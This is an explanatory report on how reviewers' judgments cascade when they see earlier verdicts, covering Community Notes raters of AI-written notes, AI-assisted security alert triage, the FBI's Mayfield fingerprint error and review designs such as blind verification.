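Better predictions of ratings don't guarantee better judgments about notes. The rule could give a large weight to anyone whose ratings are fairly predictable, including a partisan who rejects every note from the other side without reading it, or someone who has become good at guessing the consensus. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that their weights are the most efficient of their kind, assuming that people report what they think. They leave open whether the new rule would encourage people to do so.

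### Raters who judge AI-written notes

Since July 2025, X has let outside developers build AI systems that write notes. X labels these notes as AI-created, and human raters judge them alongside the notes that people write. The raters are therefore reviewers of AI output in the sense used here, although they are volunteers who don't have to rate any particular note.

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers September 2025 to March 2026. In that time, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, 7.4% of the total, and their monthly share reached 12.7% by the end. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Most notes never get enough support or enough ratings for a verdict. Among those that did, raters found 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes helpful.

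Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a closer comparison using their own AI writer, which published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare these notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

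In this comparison, X nevertheless displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes. The AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. The human notes on these posts were displayed about twice as often as the average human note in R Street's data, so the AI writers' large advantage in that data may come partly from the posts they write about.

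To allow for the difference in timing, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes still did better, with an average helpfulness of 0.21 against 0.18. But they didn't know the order in which people had read the notes. Someone who reads a human note first may learn facts from it that help her judge the AI note, so her two ratings aren't independent.

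The incentive to agree could weaken this check. If 89% of AI notes with a verdict turn out to be helpful, a contributor can match the verdict 89% of the time by rating every one of them helpful without reading it. That is well above the documented threshold of 66%. Doing the same with human notes would match the verdict 68.5% of the time, barely above the threshold. As AI writers improve, a contributor gains less by checking their notes, which she can identify by their label.

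No study has shown that raters approve notes because they expect others to, and at least some raters seem to read carefully. Columbia Journalism Review found an AI note that assumed Donald Trump's presidency had ended for good in January 2021, and raters voted against it. However, the ratings may also influence later notes. In its announcement, quoted by The Week (2025), X said it hopes ratings will help developers improve their AI writers. If raters are approving notes because they expect others to, developers will be training their systems partly on those expectations.

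### Reddit moderators and predicted reception

Experienced moderators can use information about other people's opinions without simply following it. Lambert, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Ps and Qs*, gave five Reddit moderators a tool for finding and rewarding good contributions. It extends the usual moderation queue with an AI prediction of how well the community will receive a post or comment. Four of the five moderators had 6 to 14 years of experience.

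The Reddit moderators combined the prediction with the response a contribution had actually received and with their own judgment. They also looked for contributions where the prediction and the response didn't match and examined them more closely, since these might be good posts that the community had overlooked. In the experiments with film reviews, by contrast, a disagreement between a peer and the AI made people trust the AI less, whether the AI was right or wrong.

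The study is small, and its task had unusually low stakes, since praising a mediocre comment does much less harm than wrongly removing a post and silencing its author. Community reception also differs from a colleague's verdict. Lambert and colleagues cite earlier research in which some moderators wanted to reward what their community valued instead of imposing their own taste. For those moderators, the community's opinion helps determine which comments deserve reward, whereas a colleague's opinion is only evidence of whether a post breaks a rule.

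### Colleagues' votes, hidden or visible

No published study appears to have directly tested whether working moderators decide differently when they can see colleagues' decisions on the same post. Koshy and colleagues came close to having what such a test would need when they designed Venire, which sends difficult Reddit cases to a panel of moderators.

The researchers showed moderators two mock-ups. In one, several moderators vote on a case, and each can see the others' votes only after casting her own. In the other, moderators leave suggestions that everyone can see, and any of them can make the final decision. The researchers used the mock-ups to find out what moderators wanted, not to compare their decisions under the two designs.

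Venire also uses past decisions in moderation logs to learn how each member of a team tends to decide, and it recommends a panel when it predicts that they will disagree. In simulations, sending about a third of cases to a panel achieved most of the gain in consistency from sending all of them. On a smaller set of labels, based on a real Reddit rule, this required sending about 60% of cases.

If moderators were following one another when they made the logged decisions, the model would overestimate how often their private judgments agree. It would then recommend too few panels for cases where those judgments differ. A team could check for this by hiding earlier decisions from moderators on a random sample of posts and comparing their rate of disagreement with the rate the model predicts.

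## Security teams that see how similar alerts were closed

A wrongly removed post can lead to an appeal, but a wrongly closed security alert seldom does. Security tools nevertheless reuse past closures as precedents for analysts and as training data for AI recommendations.

### From alert to disposition

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for intrusions. Detection rules search activity logs for suspicious patterns and raise alerts, and software may group related alerts into an incident. In triage, an analyst gathers evidence from several systems, decides whether the activity is harmless or needs escalation, and records the result.

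To close an incident in Microsoft Sentinel, a security platform, an analyst must classify it as a true positive, a benign positive (suspicious but expected), undetermined, or one of two kinds of false positive, one for faulty alert logic and one for faulty data.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from a security operations center that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% came from real attacks, and 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business explanation. At ten minutes each, 24,000 alerts would take 500 analysts an eight-hour shift to review, and two or three of the alerts would be real attacks. A team that closed every alert unread would be right 99.99% of the time, so a high rate of correct closures is weak evidence that a team would catch an attack.

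### Which past cases an analyst sees

Sentinel has a panel that lists the 20 most similar incidents from about two weeks of data. According to Microsoft, incidents count as similar if they involve the same users, devices or other entities, come from the same detection rule, or share details such as the title. For each one, the panel shows who last handled it and, if it is closed, the reason for closing. The analyst can open the full record to read colleagues' comments, but sees the name and closing reason first. At the Scottish screening centre, pairs of readers agreed more when the more experienced one went first. A senior analyst's name on a closure could have a similar effect.

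In Defender, another Microsoft platform, the guided response assistant recommends dispositions and shows similar incidents. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, by Freitas and colleagues at Microsoft, explains how the 2024 version chose those incidents. The system turned the list of detectors behind an incident into a single code. It then searched up to 180 days of the same organisation's history for incidents with the same code and triage recommendation. If it found fewer than five, it added incidents with the same code but a different recommendation, and then incidents with similar numerical descriptions.

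The code identifies only the detectors that were set off, not the user, device or file, so an attack and a routine backup that set off the same detectors get the same code.

The order of the search also favours precedents that agree with the AI. Suppose a company has had 100 incidents with the same code, 70 with the recommendation "false positive" and 30 with "true positive". If the AI recommends "false positive" for a new incident, all five precedents will come from the 70. Five chosen at random would include at least one of the 30 about 84% of the time. An analyst who sees five matching cases may take them as support for the recommendation, although the system selected them to match it. In its current documentation, Microsoft says only that machine learning identifies similar incidents, so the order may have changed.

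### How closures become recommendations

The 2024 system retrained its triage model every week on the grades that customers' analysts had given to incidents. If the alerts in an incident had different grades, the majority grade became the label, and ties counted as true positives. The model also took into account which organisation an incident came from, so it could learn each team's tendencies. That helps when a team knows its own network well, but the model can also learn a team's bad habits.

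Other vendors' systems also learn from analysts. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) presents a system developed largely at the security company Sophos. According to *CORTEX* (2025), the system imitates analysts' actions to close harmless alerts automatically and escalate critical ones.

Newer versions of Microsoft's guided response also make recommendations based on threat intelligence, such as whether an internet address is known to be malicious. These recommendations can contradict a team's past closures, which a model trained only on those closures would tend to repeat.

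### What Microsoft's tests measured

Freitas and colleagues compared the model's recommendations with the analysts' grades on incidents that they had held back from training. These are the results for one region:

| Analysts' grade | Model: true positive | Model: benign positive | Model: false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 929 | 170 | 50 |
| Benign positive | 62 | 4,748 | 45 |
| False positive | 66 | 221 | 2,869 |

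The model agreed with the analysts on 93% of incidents. It labelled as benign or false 220 (19%) of the 1,149 incidents that analysts had graded as true positives. Freitas and colleagues call this error rare, but their rate of 2.4% is a share of all 9,160 incidents. Customers would see fewer of these errors, because the live system withholds less certain recommendations and makes one for only 41% of incidents.

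The test can't show whether the analysts were right. If an analyst closed a real attack as a false positive and the model did the same, it counts as a success in the table. Freitas and colleagues also split incidents from the same period between training and testing. If a team had wrongly closed the same attack ten times, some of those closures could be in the training data and others in the test data, where the model would be scored as correct for repeating the mistake.

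In a separate test, Microsoft's security researchers judged 94% of the similar incidents to be relevant. They based this on shared attack patterns and entities, not on whether analysts had closed the earlier incidents correctly. Customers responded positively to 89% of recommendations, another measure of agreement. All these figures come from Microsoft.

### One hurried closure, step by step

The following example is invented, but it uses features of the kind described above.

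An intruder steals the password of an account that a company uses to install software overnight. On Monday, a rule raises an alert because the account has run a disguised script. An analyst with a long queue assumes the script is part of an installation and closes the alert as a false positive after a minute.

On Wednesday, the intruder runs the script on a second machine. Another analyst opens the new alert and sees that a colleague closed one on Monday for the same rule and account. He assumes she investigated it, so he closes the new one too. By the following week, the team has closed five of these alerts.

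The weekly training run then includes five incidents labelled "false positive". The labels don't show that all five depend on one guess. Five labels may have little effect among thousands from other companies, but the model also has data on which company they came from. When a sixth alert arrives, the assistant recommends "false positive" and lists the five earlier closures as similar incidents.

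Finally, a senior analyst decides that the alert is wasting everyone's time. Microsoft lets her create an automation rule directly from the open incident, and she sets it to close future incidents from the same detection rule. The original closure will disappear from Sentinel's panel after about two weeks and from guided response after 180 days, but the automation rule will remain in place.

Every decision in this chain except the first is fairly reasonable, since most alerts like these are harmless. The company will probably discover the mistake only if the intruder sets off a different rule or does visible damage. Even then, someone would have to trace the closures back, correct the five labels and delete the automation rule.

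### Suppressions that outlast their reasons

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's study provides independent evidence about the last step. They examined nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions, which stop a rule from raising alerts in specified circumstances, 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years, and most of those removed were removed within their first year.

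Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that this happens because people usually review a rule when it has raised an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alerts that would lead someone to reconsider it. Some rules were the only ones covering an attack technique. Exclusions on these rules lasted about as long as those on other rules, although there were only 71 such exclusions. About 64% of the exclusions based on file paths would also apply to an intruder with no special privileges who chose the right filename.

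A lasting exclusion may be correct, since a backup program that is harmless today will probably be harmless in three years. The study also covers a public collection, and an individual SOC may review its exclusions more or less often.

### How reliable past dispositions are

Few published figures show how often analysts close real attacks by mistake. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, reports that experienced analysts typically detect 85% to 90% of true positives and reject 70% to 80% of false positives. It attributes these figures to operational data without saying where the data came from. If they are roughly right, analysts misclassify 10% to 15% of real threats.

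Analysts also disagree about what matters in a case. In *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (2025), two SOC experts independently marked which events in a sequence deserved attention. Their answers were identical in about 40% of cases and had little in common in about 20%. These figures are only indirect evidence of how often analysts would close the same alert differently, because the experts weren't deciding how to close alerts.

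*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) acknowledges that analysts may label the same alert differently, and treats this as a difference in standards or context, not as an error. The paper's AI agent, developed mainly at the technology company Baidu, learns from analysts' decisions to dismiss or escalate alerts. It must escalate every alert in its training set that the analysts escalated. On later alerts, it escalated all of those that analysts had escalated in three of four scenarios, and 81% of them in the fourth.

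An attack that the analysts had dismissed counts as harmless in this test too, so an agent could get a perfect score while repeating their mistakes. Chen and colleagues include a partial safeguard in which the company checks a sample of the alerts the agent closed after deployment, and any missed threat triggers retraining.

A past disposition can also become outdated. Chen and colleagues give the example of a threat that analysts once had to escalate but can dismiss now that the firewall blocks it. The reverse can happen if an intruder takes over an account that used to be harmless.

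### Analysts working with AI triage

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied analysts at a university security operations center who could use an AI agent to gather evidence and draft reports. The researchers were independent of any vendor but had built the agent themselves. Across 108 tickets, analysts reused at least part of the draft's text in 91% of cases but kept its verdict in only 67%.

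The analysts' changes mostly made the outcome milder. In 34 tickets they deleted the action the AI had recommended, and they never added one. Of the 40 cases the AI had called uncertain, they closed 26 as benign. In seven cases the AI labelled the alert malicious and the analyst labelled it benign. Banstola and colleagues consider one of the seven a clear AI error and the other six judgement calls.

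In 26 tickets, analysts also removed the AI's statement of uncertainty before filing the report. They may have had good reasons, but anyone who later uses those tickets as precedents will see a firm verdict. The study can't show how often the analysts were right, because nobody independently checked the verdicts. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the AI, and three people handled 100 of the 108.

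Microsoft has run a randomised trial of its own phishing agent, which judges emails that employees report as suspicious. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, recruited 167 professional analysts to classify 25 emails each. One group saw the AI's verdicts and explanations, and a control group didn't. The real AI had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono replaced some of its verdicts with wrong ones. The table shows how often analysts gave the same verdict as the AI:

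| AI's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Non-malicious, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Non-malicious, wrong | 46% | 17% |

Only the last two differences are statistically significant. Seeing a wrong "non-malicious" verdict raised the share of analysts who missed the attack from 17% to 46%. Part of this increase could come from the order of the emails, because the group that saw the verdicts also had the emails sorted, with those the AI labeled malicious at the top, while the control group saw them in random order. A third group saw the sorted emails without the verdicts, but Bono doesn't compare that group's error rates with these.

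Analysts followed the AI selectively. Disagreement with wrong "non-malicious" verdicts fell 29 percentage points from 83%, a 35% reduction, while disagreement with correct ones fell 21 points from 35%, a 60% reduction. Each analyst's queue contained 19 correct "non-malicious" verdicts and one wrong one. Seeing the verdicts therefore prevented about four false alarms per queue and added about 0.3 missed attacks. The extra trust does net harm only if a missed attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm, which is quite possible for a successful phishing email.

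Bono concludes that analysts needn't review emails that the AI considers harmless, because they would probably agree with it anyway. Microsoft's product already closes these automatically. But even the analysts who saw the AI's verdict caught 54% of the attacks it missed, and automatic closure would let through every attack the AI misses. The argument for automatic closure is therefore that it saves analysts' time.

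### The experiment that is missing

Bono's trial randomly showed or hid an AI's verdict. No published study appears to have done the same with colleagues' decisions on similar alerts in a security operations centre (SOC). The risk that similar-incident panels cause cascades is therefore inferred from how the tools work and from experiments in other fields, such as the trial in which pathologists moved towards a colleague's diagnosis.

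Seeing that similar alerts were closed could influence analysts, because a precedent can make a ten-minute investigation seem less worthwhile, as in the model where checking takes effort, and analysts already expect most alerts to be harmless. But analysts also have their own evidence, which might limit the effect, since participants in urn experiments tended to give their own evidence too much weight. These arguments don't establish how often an analyst with a real suspicion abandons it after seeing five closures.

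There is also little research on closely related questions. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies have examined how displayed trust signals affect analysts' decisions. *Cry Wolf* (2020) introduced an open platform for controlled experiments with analysts and announced a study of anchoring planned for that summer.

### The case for showing precedents

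Many alerts are harmless for reasons that only the organisation knows. Of the 26 uncertain cases that analysts at the university closed as benign, 15 came from one rule that detects a service for making a private computer reachable from the internet. The AI treated this as suspicious, but the analysts knew that students often use the service on their own devices. A new analyst might make the same mistake, and a list of earlier closures would help her avoid it.

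Most closures are also correct. Suppose 20 of 1,000 alerts are real threats. If analysts catch 87.5% of the threats and reject 75% of the false alarms, in line with the figures in *SIR-Bench*, they would close 735 harmless alerts correctly and two or three real threats by mistake. About one closure in 300 would hide a threat, so an analyst who followed a randomly chosen closure would nearly always be right.

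Precedents are especially useful to new staff. Student analysts at the university SOC stay only one or two years, so the team keeps losing what they have learned. *RADAMS* (2021) mentions an earlier system that gave novices suggestions based on senior analysts' past work. For experienced analysts, the main benefit is speed. In *What's new*, Microsoft's announcement of the Sentinel panel, Abramovitch (2022) argues that related incidents help analysts reach the right decision faster.

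The panel can also help analysts find incidents that belong to the same attack, which is the first use Abramovitch gives for it. In the invented example, five alerts about one account on different machines within two weeks should have made someone suspicious. The same list can suggest either a harmless routine or a spreading intrusion, and the label "false positive" beside each entry encourages the harmless reading.

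Consistency is a weaker argument for showing verdicts, because a team can achieve it in other ways. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) finds that giving investigations an explicit structure measurably improves analysts' consistency. Sentinel's task lists, which set out the steps for each type of incident, can provide that structure without showing analysts their colleagues' verdicts.

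Precedents may be more useful if they come with reasons the next analyst can check, like those in the conference reviews. If the note on an earlier alert were "this account installs software on Tuesday nights," she could see that this reason doesn't cover an alert that came on a Thursday.

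## A fingerprint error confirmed by one examiner after another

In 2004, FBI fingerprint examiners made a mistake that began with the output of an automated search. People then checked that output one after another, much as reviewers check an AI flag. A wrongly closed security alert may never be discovered, but this mistake was, and a government inquiry recorded much of what each examiner knew when he agreed with it.

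On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. Spanish police recovered a partial fingerprint from a bag of detonators found in a van near a station. In May, the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, because its laboratory had matched the print to his left index finger. He spent two weeks in jail, until the Spanish police matched the print to someone else. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reconstructs what happened.

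### What each examiner knew

The FBI's search system held the prints of more than 47 million people. Terry Green, an examiner, marked seven points on the Madrid print where a ridge ends or splits in two, and the program looked for similar patterns. It returned 20 candidates from the criminal file. Mayfield, whose prints were on file because of a teenage arrest, ranked fourth. Green saw an identification number but no name. He decided that the prints matched and, following normal practice, didn't compare the remaining candidates.

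FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every match. John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience who was working on contract, verified this one on 19 March. He knew that a colleague had already declared a match.

Michael Wieners, a unit chief, had looked at the two prints on Green's screen and said the comparison looked good. He later agreed with both men without fully examining the prints himself. The upper left of the Madrid print had details he couldn't find on Mayfield's finger, and this gave him "heartburn from the get-go". He accepted Green's explanation that this part came from a separate touch.

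Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and both noticed differences, but neither man's doubts entered the record. One decided the comparison was too difficult for the time he had. The other was worried about the upper left, gave the prints back to Green and may have mentioned his concerns in passing.

The Spanish police, who knew the FBI's conclusion, compared the prints themselves and reported a negative result on 13 April. Within two days, and before asking for their reasons, the FBI laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident". Wieners then flew to Madrid to explain the match. He came home expecting the Spanish to agree, but Spanish officials later said they had only promised to look again.

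The Spanish police had disputed the match, but the FBI's affidavit for the arrest warrant said that they were believed to be satisfied with it and that Massey and Wieners had both verified it. On 17 May, the judge said in court that, as far as he knew, the Spanish agreed.

Mayfield's lawyers then chose an outside expert, Kenneth Moses, from three the FBI laboratory had recommended, and the court appointed him. On 19 May, Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the FBI learned that the Spanish police had matched it to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whose prints weren't in the FBI's database.

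### What misled the first examiner

Green matched 15 features of the Madrid print to Mayfield's finger. Other FBI examiners later matched ten of the same features to Daoud's. The Inspector General's office found no systematic study of how rare it is for two people's prints to be this similar, but in the published examples, prints from different people shared no more than eight or nine features in sequence.

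Searching a huge database makes a rare resemblance much easier to find. Suppose only one finger in 100 million would match a given print this closely by chance. If detectives already have a suspect and compare all ten of his fingers, the chance of a misleading match is one in ten million. If they search the fingers of 47 million people, they should expect four or five such matches.

After the error, the FBI convened a panel of experts, one of whom had spent 14 years on a board that investigated mistaken identifications. He recalled 25 to 30 of them, all but one from computer searches. This isn't an error rate, because he didn't say how many correct identifications came from searches, but it is consistent with searches making mistakes more likely. Something similar probably happens with AI flags, because the harmless posts that a classifier wrongly flags are the ones it scores as most like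 violations, and some of them will look like violations to moderators too.

The resemblance then changed how Green read the Madrid print. After seeing Mayfield's print, he revised the type or position of five of the seven features he had marked for the search. Daoud's print later showed that Green had been right the first time about four of those five. Green also found five matching features that don't exist on Daoud's finger. The Inspector General's office calls this circular reasoning. It is a form of anchoring, although Green was anchored by the candidate's print rather than by a colleague's verdict.

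Under FBI rules, a single difference between two prints ruled out a match unless it had a valid explanation. The examiners found an explanation for each difference, but the Inspector General's office concluded that the explanations together required too many coincidences. It also criticised the examiners for relying on tiny details, such as pores, in a print too unclear to show them reliably.

### Whether the confirmations formed a cascade

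The confirmations differed in how independent they could have been:

| Examiner | Knew of an earlier match? | Made a full examination? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No | Yes | Match |
| Massey | Yes | Probably, but left no notes | Match |
| Wieners | Yes | Not at first | Match |
| Two informal examiners | At least one did | No | Unrecorded doubts |
| Spanish police | Yes | Yes | No match |
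| Moses | Yes | Yes | Match |

Wieners behaved most like someone in a cascade. He had a doubt but agreed anyway, and he told investigators that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review. His agreement therefore added little evidence, but the affidavit presented it as a verification alongside Massey's. A judge who treated the two verifications as independent would have overcounted the evidence, an error called correlation neglect.

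Massey's reasoning is unknown, because he declined to speak to investigators and FBI rules didn't require him to write it down. He waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, which suggests some care, and he didn't depend on Green for assignments or promotion.

The Inspector General's office found too little evidence to blame the FBI's verification procedure, partly because Moses reached the same conclusion without any pressure to support FBI colleagues. That argument is weaker than it looks, because Moses knew what the FBI had concluded and could have been influenced by it. He later said that once he had found eight matching features, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". According to the Inspector General's office, members of the expert panel were more critical of the procedure and called the checks by Massey and Wieners "tainted" by knowledge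 of Green's conclusion.

An examiner who didn't know Green's conclusion would still have seen the ten similar features. He would have worked under the same vague rules, and Mayfield's clear print could have changed how he read the blurred one. If 60% of examiners working alone would wrongly match a pair of prints like this, three of them would all make that mistake about 22% of the time without copying each other.

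However, the two informal examiners had doubts, and the Spanish police rejected the match even though they knew the FBI had made it. The Spanish police also had more reason to be suspicious, because the other suspects were local Moroccans and an American seemed out of place. Nobody is known to have checked the match without knowing that Green had made it, so it is impossible to tell how much of the later agreement came from the resemblance between the prints and how much from deference.

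FBI examiners told investigators that verifiers almost never refused to confirm a match. Wieners, a unit chief since 2001, had never had to settle such a disagreement, though his unit had made thousands of identifications. This could mean that first examiners were very careful, or that verification rarely caught their mistakes.

Once the FBI had committed itself to the match, other information made it harder to question. The examiners didn't know that Mayfield was a Muslim when they identified him. By the time the Spanish objected, they knew this and that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody case. Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical of the match if Mayfield had lacked these associations. Investigators had found nothing but the fingerprint to link him to the bombing.

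The FBI examiners were divided even after seeing Daoud's prints. Green still thought the print was Mayfield's. Wieners soon concluded it was Daoud's, but he no longer trusted his own objectivity and kept his opinion to himself. The laboratory first declared the print useless for identification and accepted the Spanish match only in June.

### Moving the true match down the list

The order of a candidate list is a kind of AI flag, since it shows every examiner how the software ranked the prints by similarity. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) tested whether this order influences experts. They gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 lists as part of the examiners' normal casework and varied the position of the true match. Each list had 15 candidates, for a total of 55,200 comparisons.

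When the true match was further down the list, examiners were more likely to miss it, either by ruling it out or by calling the comparison inconclusive. They also made more false matches near the top, even on lists that had the true match lower down. A verifier who receives only the pair the first examiner chose can't discover that a better candidate was further down the list.

The order of the list probably had little to do with the Mayfield error. Mayfield's print ranked only fourth, and Daoud's wasn't in the database. Green had also searched for at least seven other prints from the Madrid investigation without declaring a match, so he didn't just accept whatever the computer returned.

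### Telling verifiers what a colleague concluded

In *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) put experts in Massey's position. They asked 43 fingerprint specialists to judge the same six pairs of prints. Fifteen specialists saw only the images. Another 12 also saw conclusions that the researchers attributed to a trained examiner. The remaining 16 saw conclusions attributed to an internationally known expert, along with an official report from what they believed was a real case.

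The earlier conclusions influenced the specialists mostly by making them more cautious. Specialists who saw these conclusions gave fewer definite answers than the control group, and fewer wrong ones. They were especially reluctant to declare a match. The researchers repeated the experiment with 86 medical students, who were more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. The students made 46 errors and the specialists made four. There were twice as many students, so they made about six times as many errors per person.

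Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim (2013), in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, found similar resistance. When they told examiners that a colleague had identified someone from a print the examiners had earlier judged unsuitable, the examiners mostly still rejected it.

These results count against the idea that expert verifiers simply copy. But a specialist who would have declared a match on her own and says "inconclusive" after reading a colleague's opinion has still changed her answer because of it. If the match was correct, investigators also lose a valid lead.

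The experiment was small, and nobody's freedom depended on the answers. The specialists may also have been especially wary because the Mayfield error was recent and well known in their profession. In English breast screening, where the decisions were real, second readers were more likely to agree with a first reader's decision to recall a patient when they could see it.

### Blind verification today

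In blind verification, the second examiner doesn't know the first examiner's decision and can't see the first examiner's notes. In open verification, she knows the decision and may see the notes. These definitions come from OSAC's *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025), a statement from the organisation that coordinates forensic standards in the United States. OSAC recommends blind verification in several situations but doesn't require it.

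More than 20 years after the Mayfield error, it is still unclear whether blind verification is more accurate than non-blind verification. OSAC reports that nobody has published a complete, well-designed comparison of the two methods, and that the blind method is expensive to run. One reviewer of a best-practice document on verification from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) also objected to its wording, arguing that a check isn't "independent" if the second examiner already knows the answer. The drafters added a note to clarify the word.

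The FBI adopted blind verification for certain cases, including those that rest on a single fingerprint, as Mayfield's did. Forensic Resources' *Review of the FBI's Progress Responding to the Recommendations* quotes this from the Inspector General's 2011 follow-up report. The FBI also began requiring examiners to record what they see in the crime-scene print separately from what they find when they compare it with a candidate's. This requirement addresses Green's circular reasoning, which hiding his conclusion from Massey wouldn't have prevented.

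No survey appears to show how many laboratories use blind verification. The closest figures are for proficiency tests, which measure examiners' skill and don't check real cases. *Characterizing verification and blind proficiency testing at forensic laboratories* (Neuman, Hong and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2014 survey of 409 public laboratories in the United States, which found that 97% used proficiency tests but only 10% used blind ones.

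Hiding the first decision isn't enough if laboratories send only matches for verification, because the request then reveals what the first examiner thought. An FBI review team proposed one blind check per laboratory report. Each check would include decoy prints, and up to 10% of the checks would contain no true match. The Inspector General's office objected that verifiers would recognise the blind check and might take less care over other verifications. It recommended slipping non-matching pairs into a small share of all verifications.

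### How often such chains fail

The Mayfield case proves that several expert checks can fail together, but not how often they do, because nobody investigates a chain of checks that worked. After the error, the FBI had different examiners recheck 16 earlier matches from digital images without telling them the original conclusions. The examiners confirmed all 16, but with so few cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 17%. The Inspector General's office suggested that the FBI consider re-examining more of its roughly 1,200 matches from database searches, perhaps those that rested on a single print.

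Laboratories can get better figures by slipping test prints into ordinary casework. CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics, recommends this as a way to measure the accuracy of examiners and search software together. It describes a study in which Gardner, Neuman and Kelley reviewed 376 such prints from 144 test cases. Examiners made no false matches, which suggests that the true rate is below about 0.8% for prints like these. But few ordinary test prints are likely to have a false match in the database as close as Mayfield's, so the study provides little evidence about how often several examiners would all accept one.

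## Review designs that protect independent judgment, and what they cost

Nobody has compared all the main ways of keeping reviewers independent in a single experiment. Researchers have tested several of them separately, on different people and tasks:

| Design | Best evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer records a judgment, then sees the record | Grant reviewers still changed 47% of their scores | A few seconds per case |
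| Second reviewer works blind, and a third settles disagreements | English breast screening had fewer recalls, with no clear gain in cancers caught | More arbitration |
| Software combines independent human and AI verdicts | More accurate than AI advice in a reanalysis of ten datasets | 0.2 to 0.5 extra human judgments per case |
| Reviewer can ask for a second opinion | Nearly two thirds of people judging film reviews never asked | Little, because few people ask |
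| Reviewer sees colleagues' reasons or checks, but no verdicts | No direct test | Time to write and read notes |

None of these tests involved content moderators or security analysts.

### Recording a judgment first

People still change their answers after committing to them. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw advice, then made a final forecast. A human expert's advice had a weight of 0.55 in the final forecast (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.71), so someone who first said 100 and then heard 200 would typically end at about 155. Averaging the data another way gives a weight of 0.44, which is still substantial.

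Recording a first judgment therefore protects independence only if the team keeps and uses it, as the organisers of the grant competition did when they ignored the revised scores. A manager can also see how many reviewers upheld a flag before they knew what their colleagues thought.

Ignoring every revision would discard some good ones, since a colleague may have noticed something the reviewer missed. A team could ask reviewers to name the fact that changed their minds, although nobody seems to have tested this.

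Most tools also show the AI flag as soon as a case opens, and a judgment recorded after that is independent of colleagues but not of the AI. Delaying the flag may help only a little, judging by the experiment with news stories. (Separate AI predictions for each reviewer, which worked well in simulation, are another possible remedy.)

### Hiding the record and arbitrating

Suppose two reviewers are each right in 80% of cases, and a third, equally accurate person settles their disagreements without knowing who said what. If the second reviewer copies the first half the time, the two disagree in 16% of cases and the final decision is right 84.8% of the time. If hiding the first decision stops all the copying, they disagree in 32% of cases and the final decision is right 89.6% of the time. Per 100 cases, hiding the first decision adds 16 arbitrations and prevents about five errors.

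Hiding the decision also reduces the number of cases in which both reviewers make the same mistake, which no arbitrator ever sees.

The gain from hiding verdicts depends on how much reviewers copied each other before. Second readers in England were only about a sixth less likely to object to a recall when they could see the first reader's decision, so blinding had less copying to prevent. Blinding also won't help much if a reviewer's score depends on agreement, because she can still guess what her colleague said. A team that hides verdicts should score reviewers on cases with known answers, or on consistency, as researchers have proposed for Community Notes.

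Arbitrators' independent judgment needs protection too. In the Swedish trial, panels knew who had flagged each case and rarely recalled women whom only the AI had flagged. Hiding who flagged a case would be simple, but an arbitrator who receives only disputed cases will always know that someone disagreed. Mixing in some undisputed cases would prevent this but require still more arbitration.

### Combining independent human and AI verdicts

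*Beyond AI advice* tests a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their shared answer is the final decision. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without AI advice. At least one person therefore always agrees with the outcome.

The researchers tested the procedure on ten existing datasets rather than with live reviewers. The datasets contained more than 41,000 judgments, some made with AI advice and some without. For each case, the researchers applied the rule to every possible pair of people who had judged it unaided and calculated how often the result was right. They compared this with the accuracy of people who had received the AI's advice.

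| Task | Gain over AI advice, in percentage points | Human judgments per case |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, 109 clinicians | 3.3 | 1.33 |
| Skin cancer, 20 dermatologists | 4.7 | 1.35 |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 2.2 | 1.20 |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| Predicting rearrest | 5.8 | 1.38 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 6.7 | 1.49 |
| Deepfake videos | 4.6 | 1.42 |
| News headlines | 3.0 | 1.48 |
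| Sentiment of book reviews | 2.2 | 1.22 |
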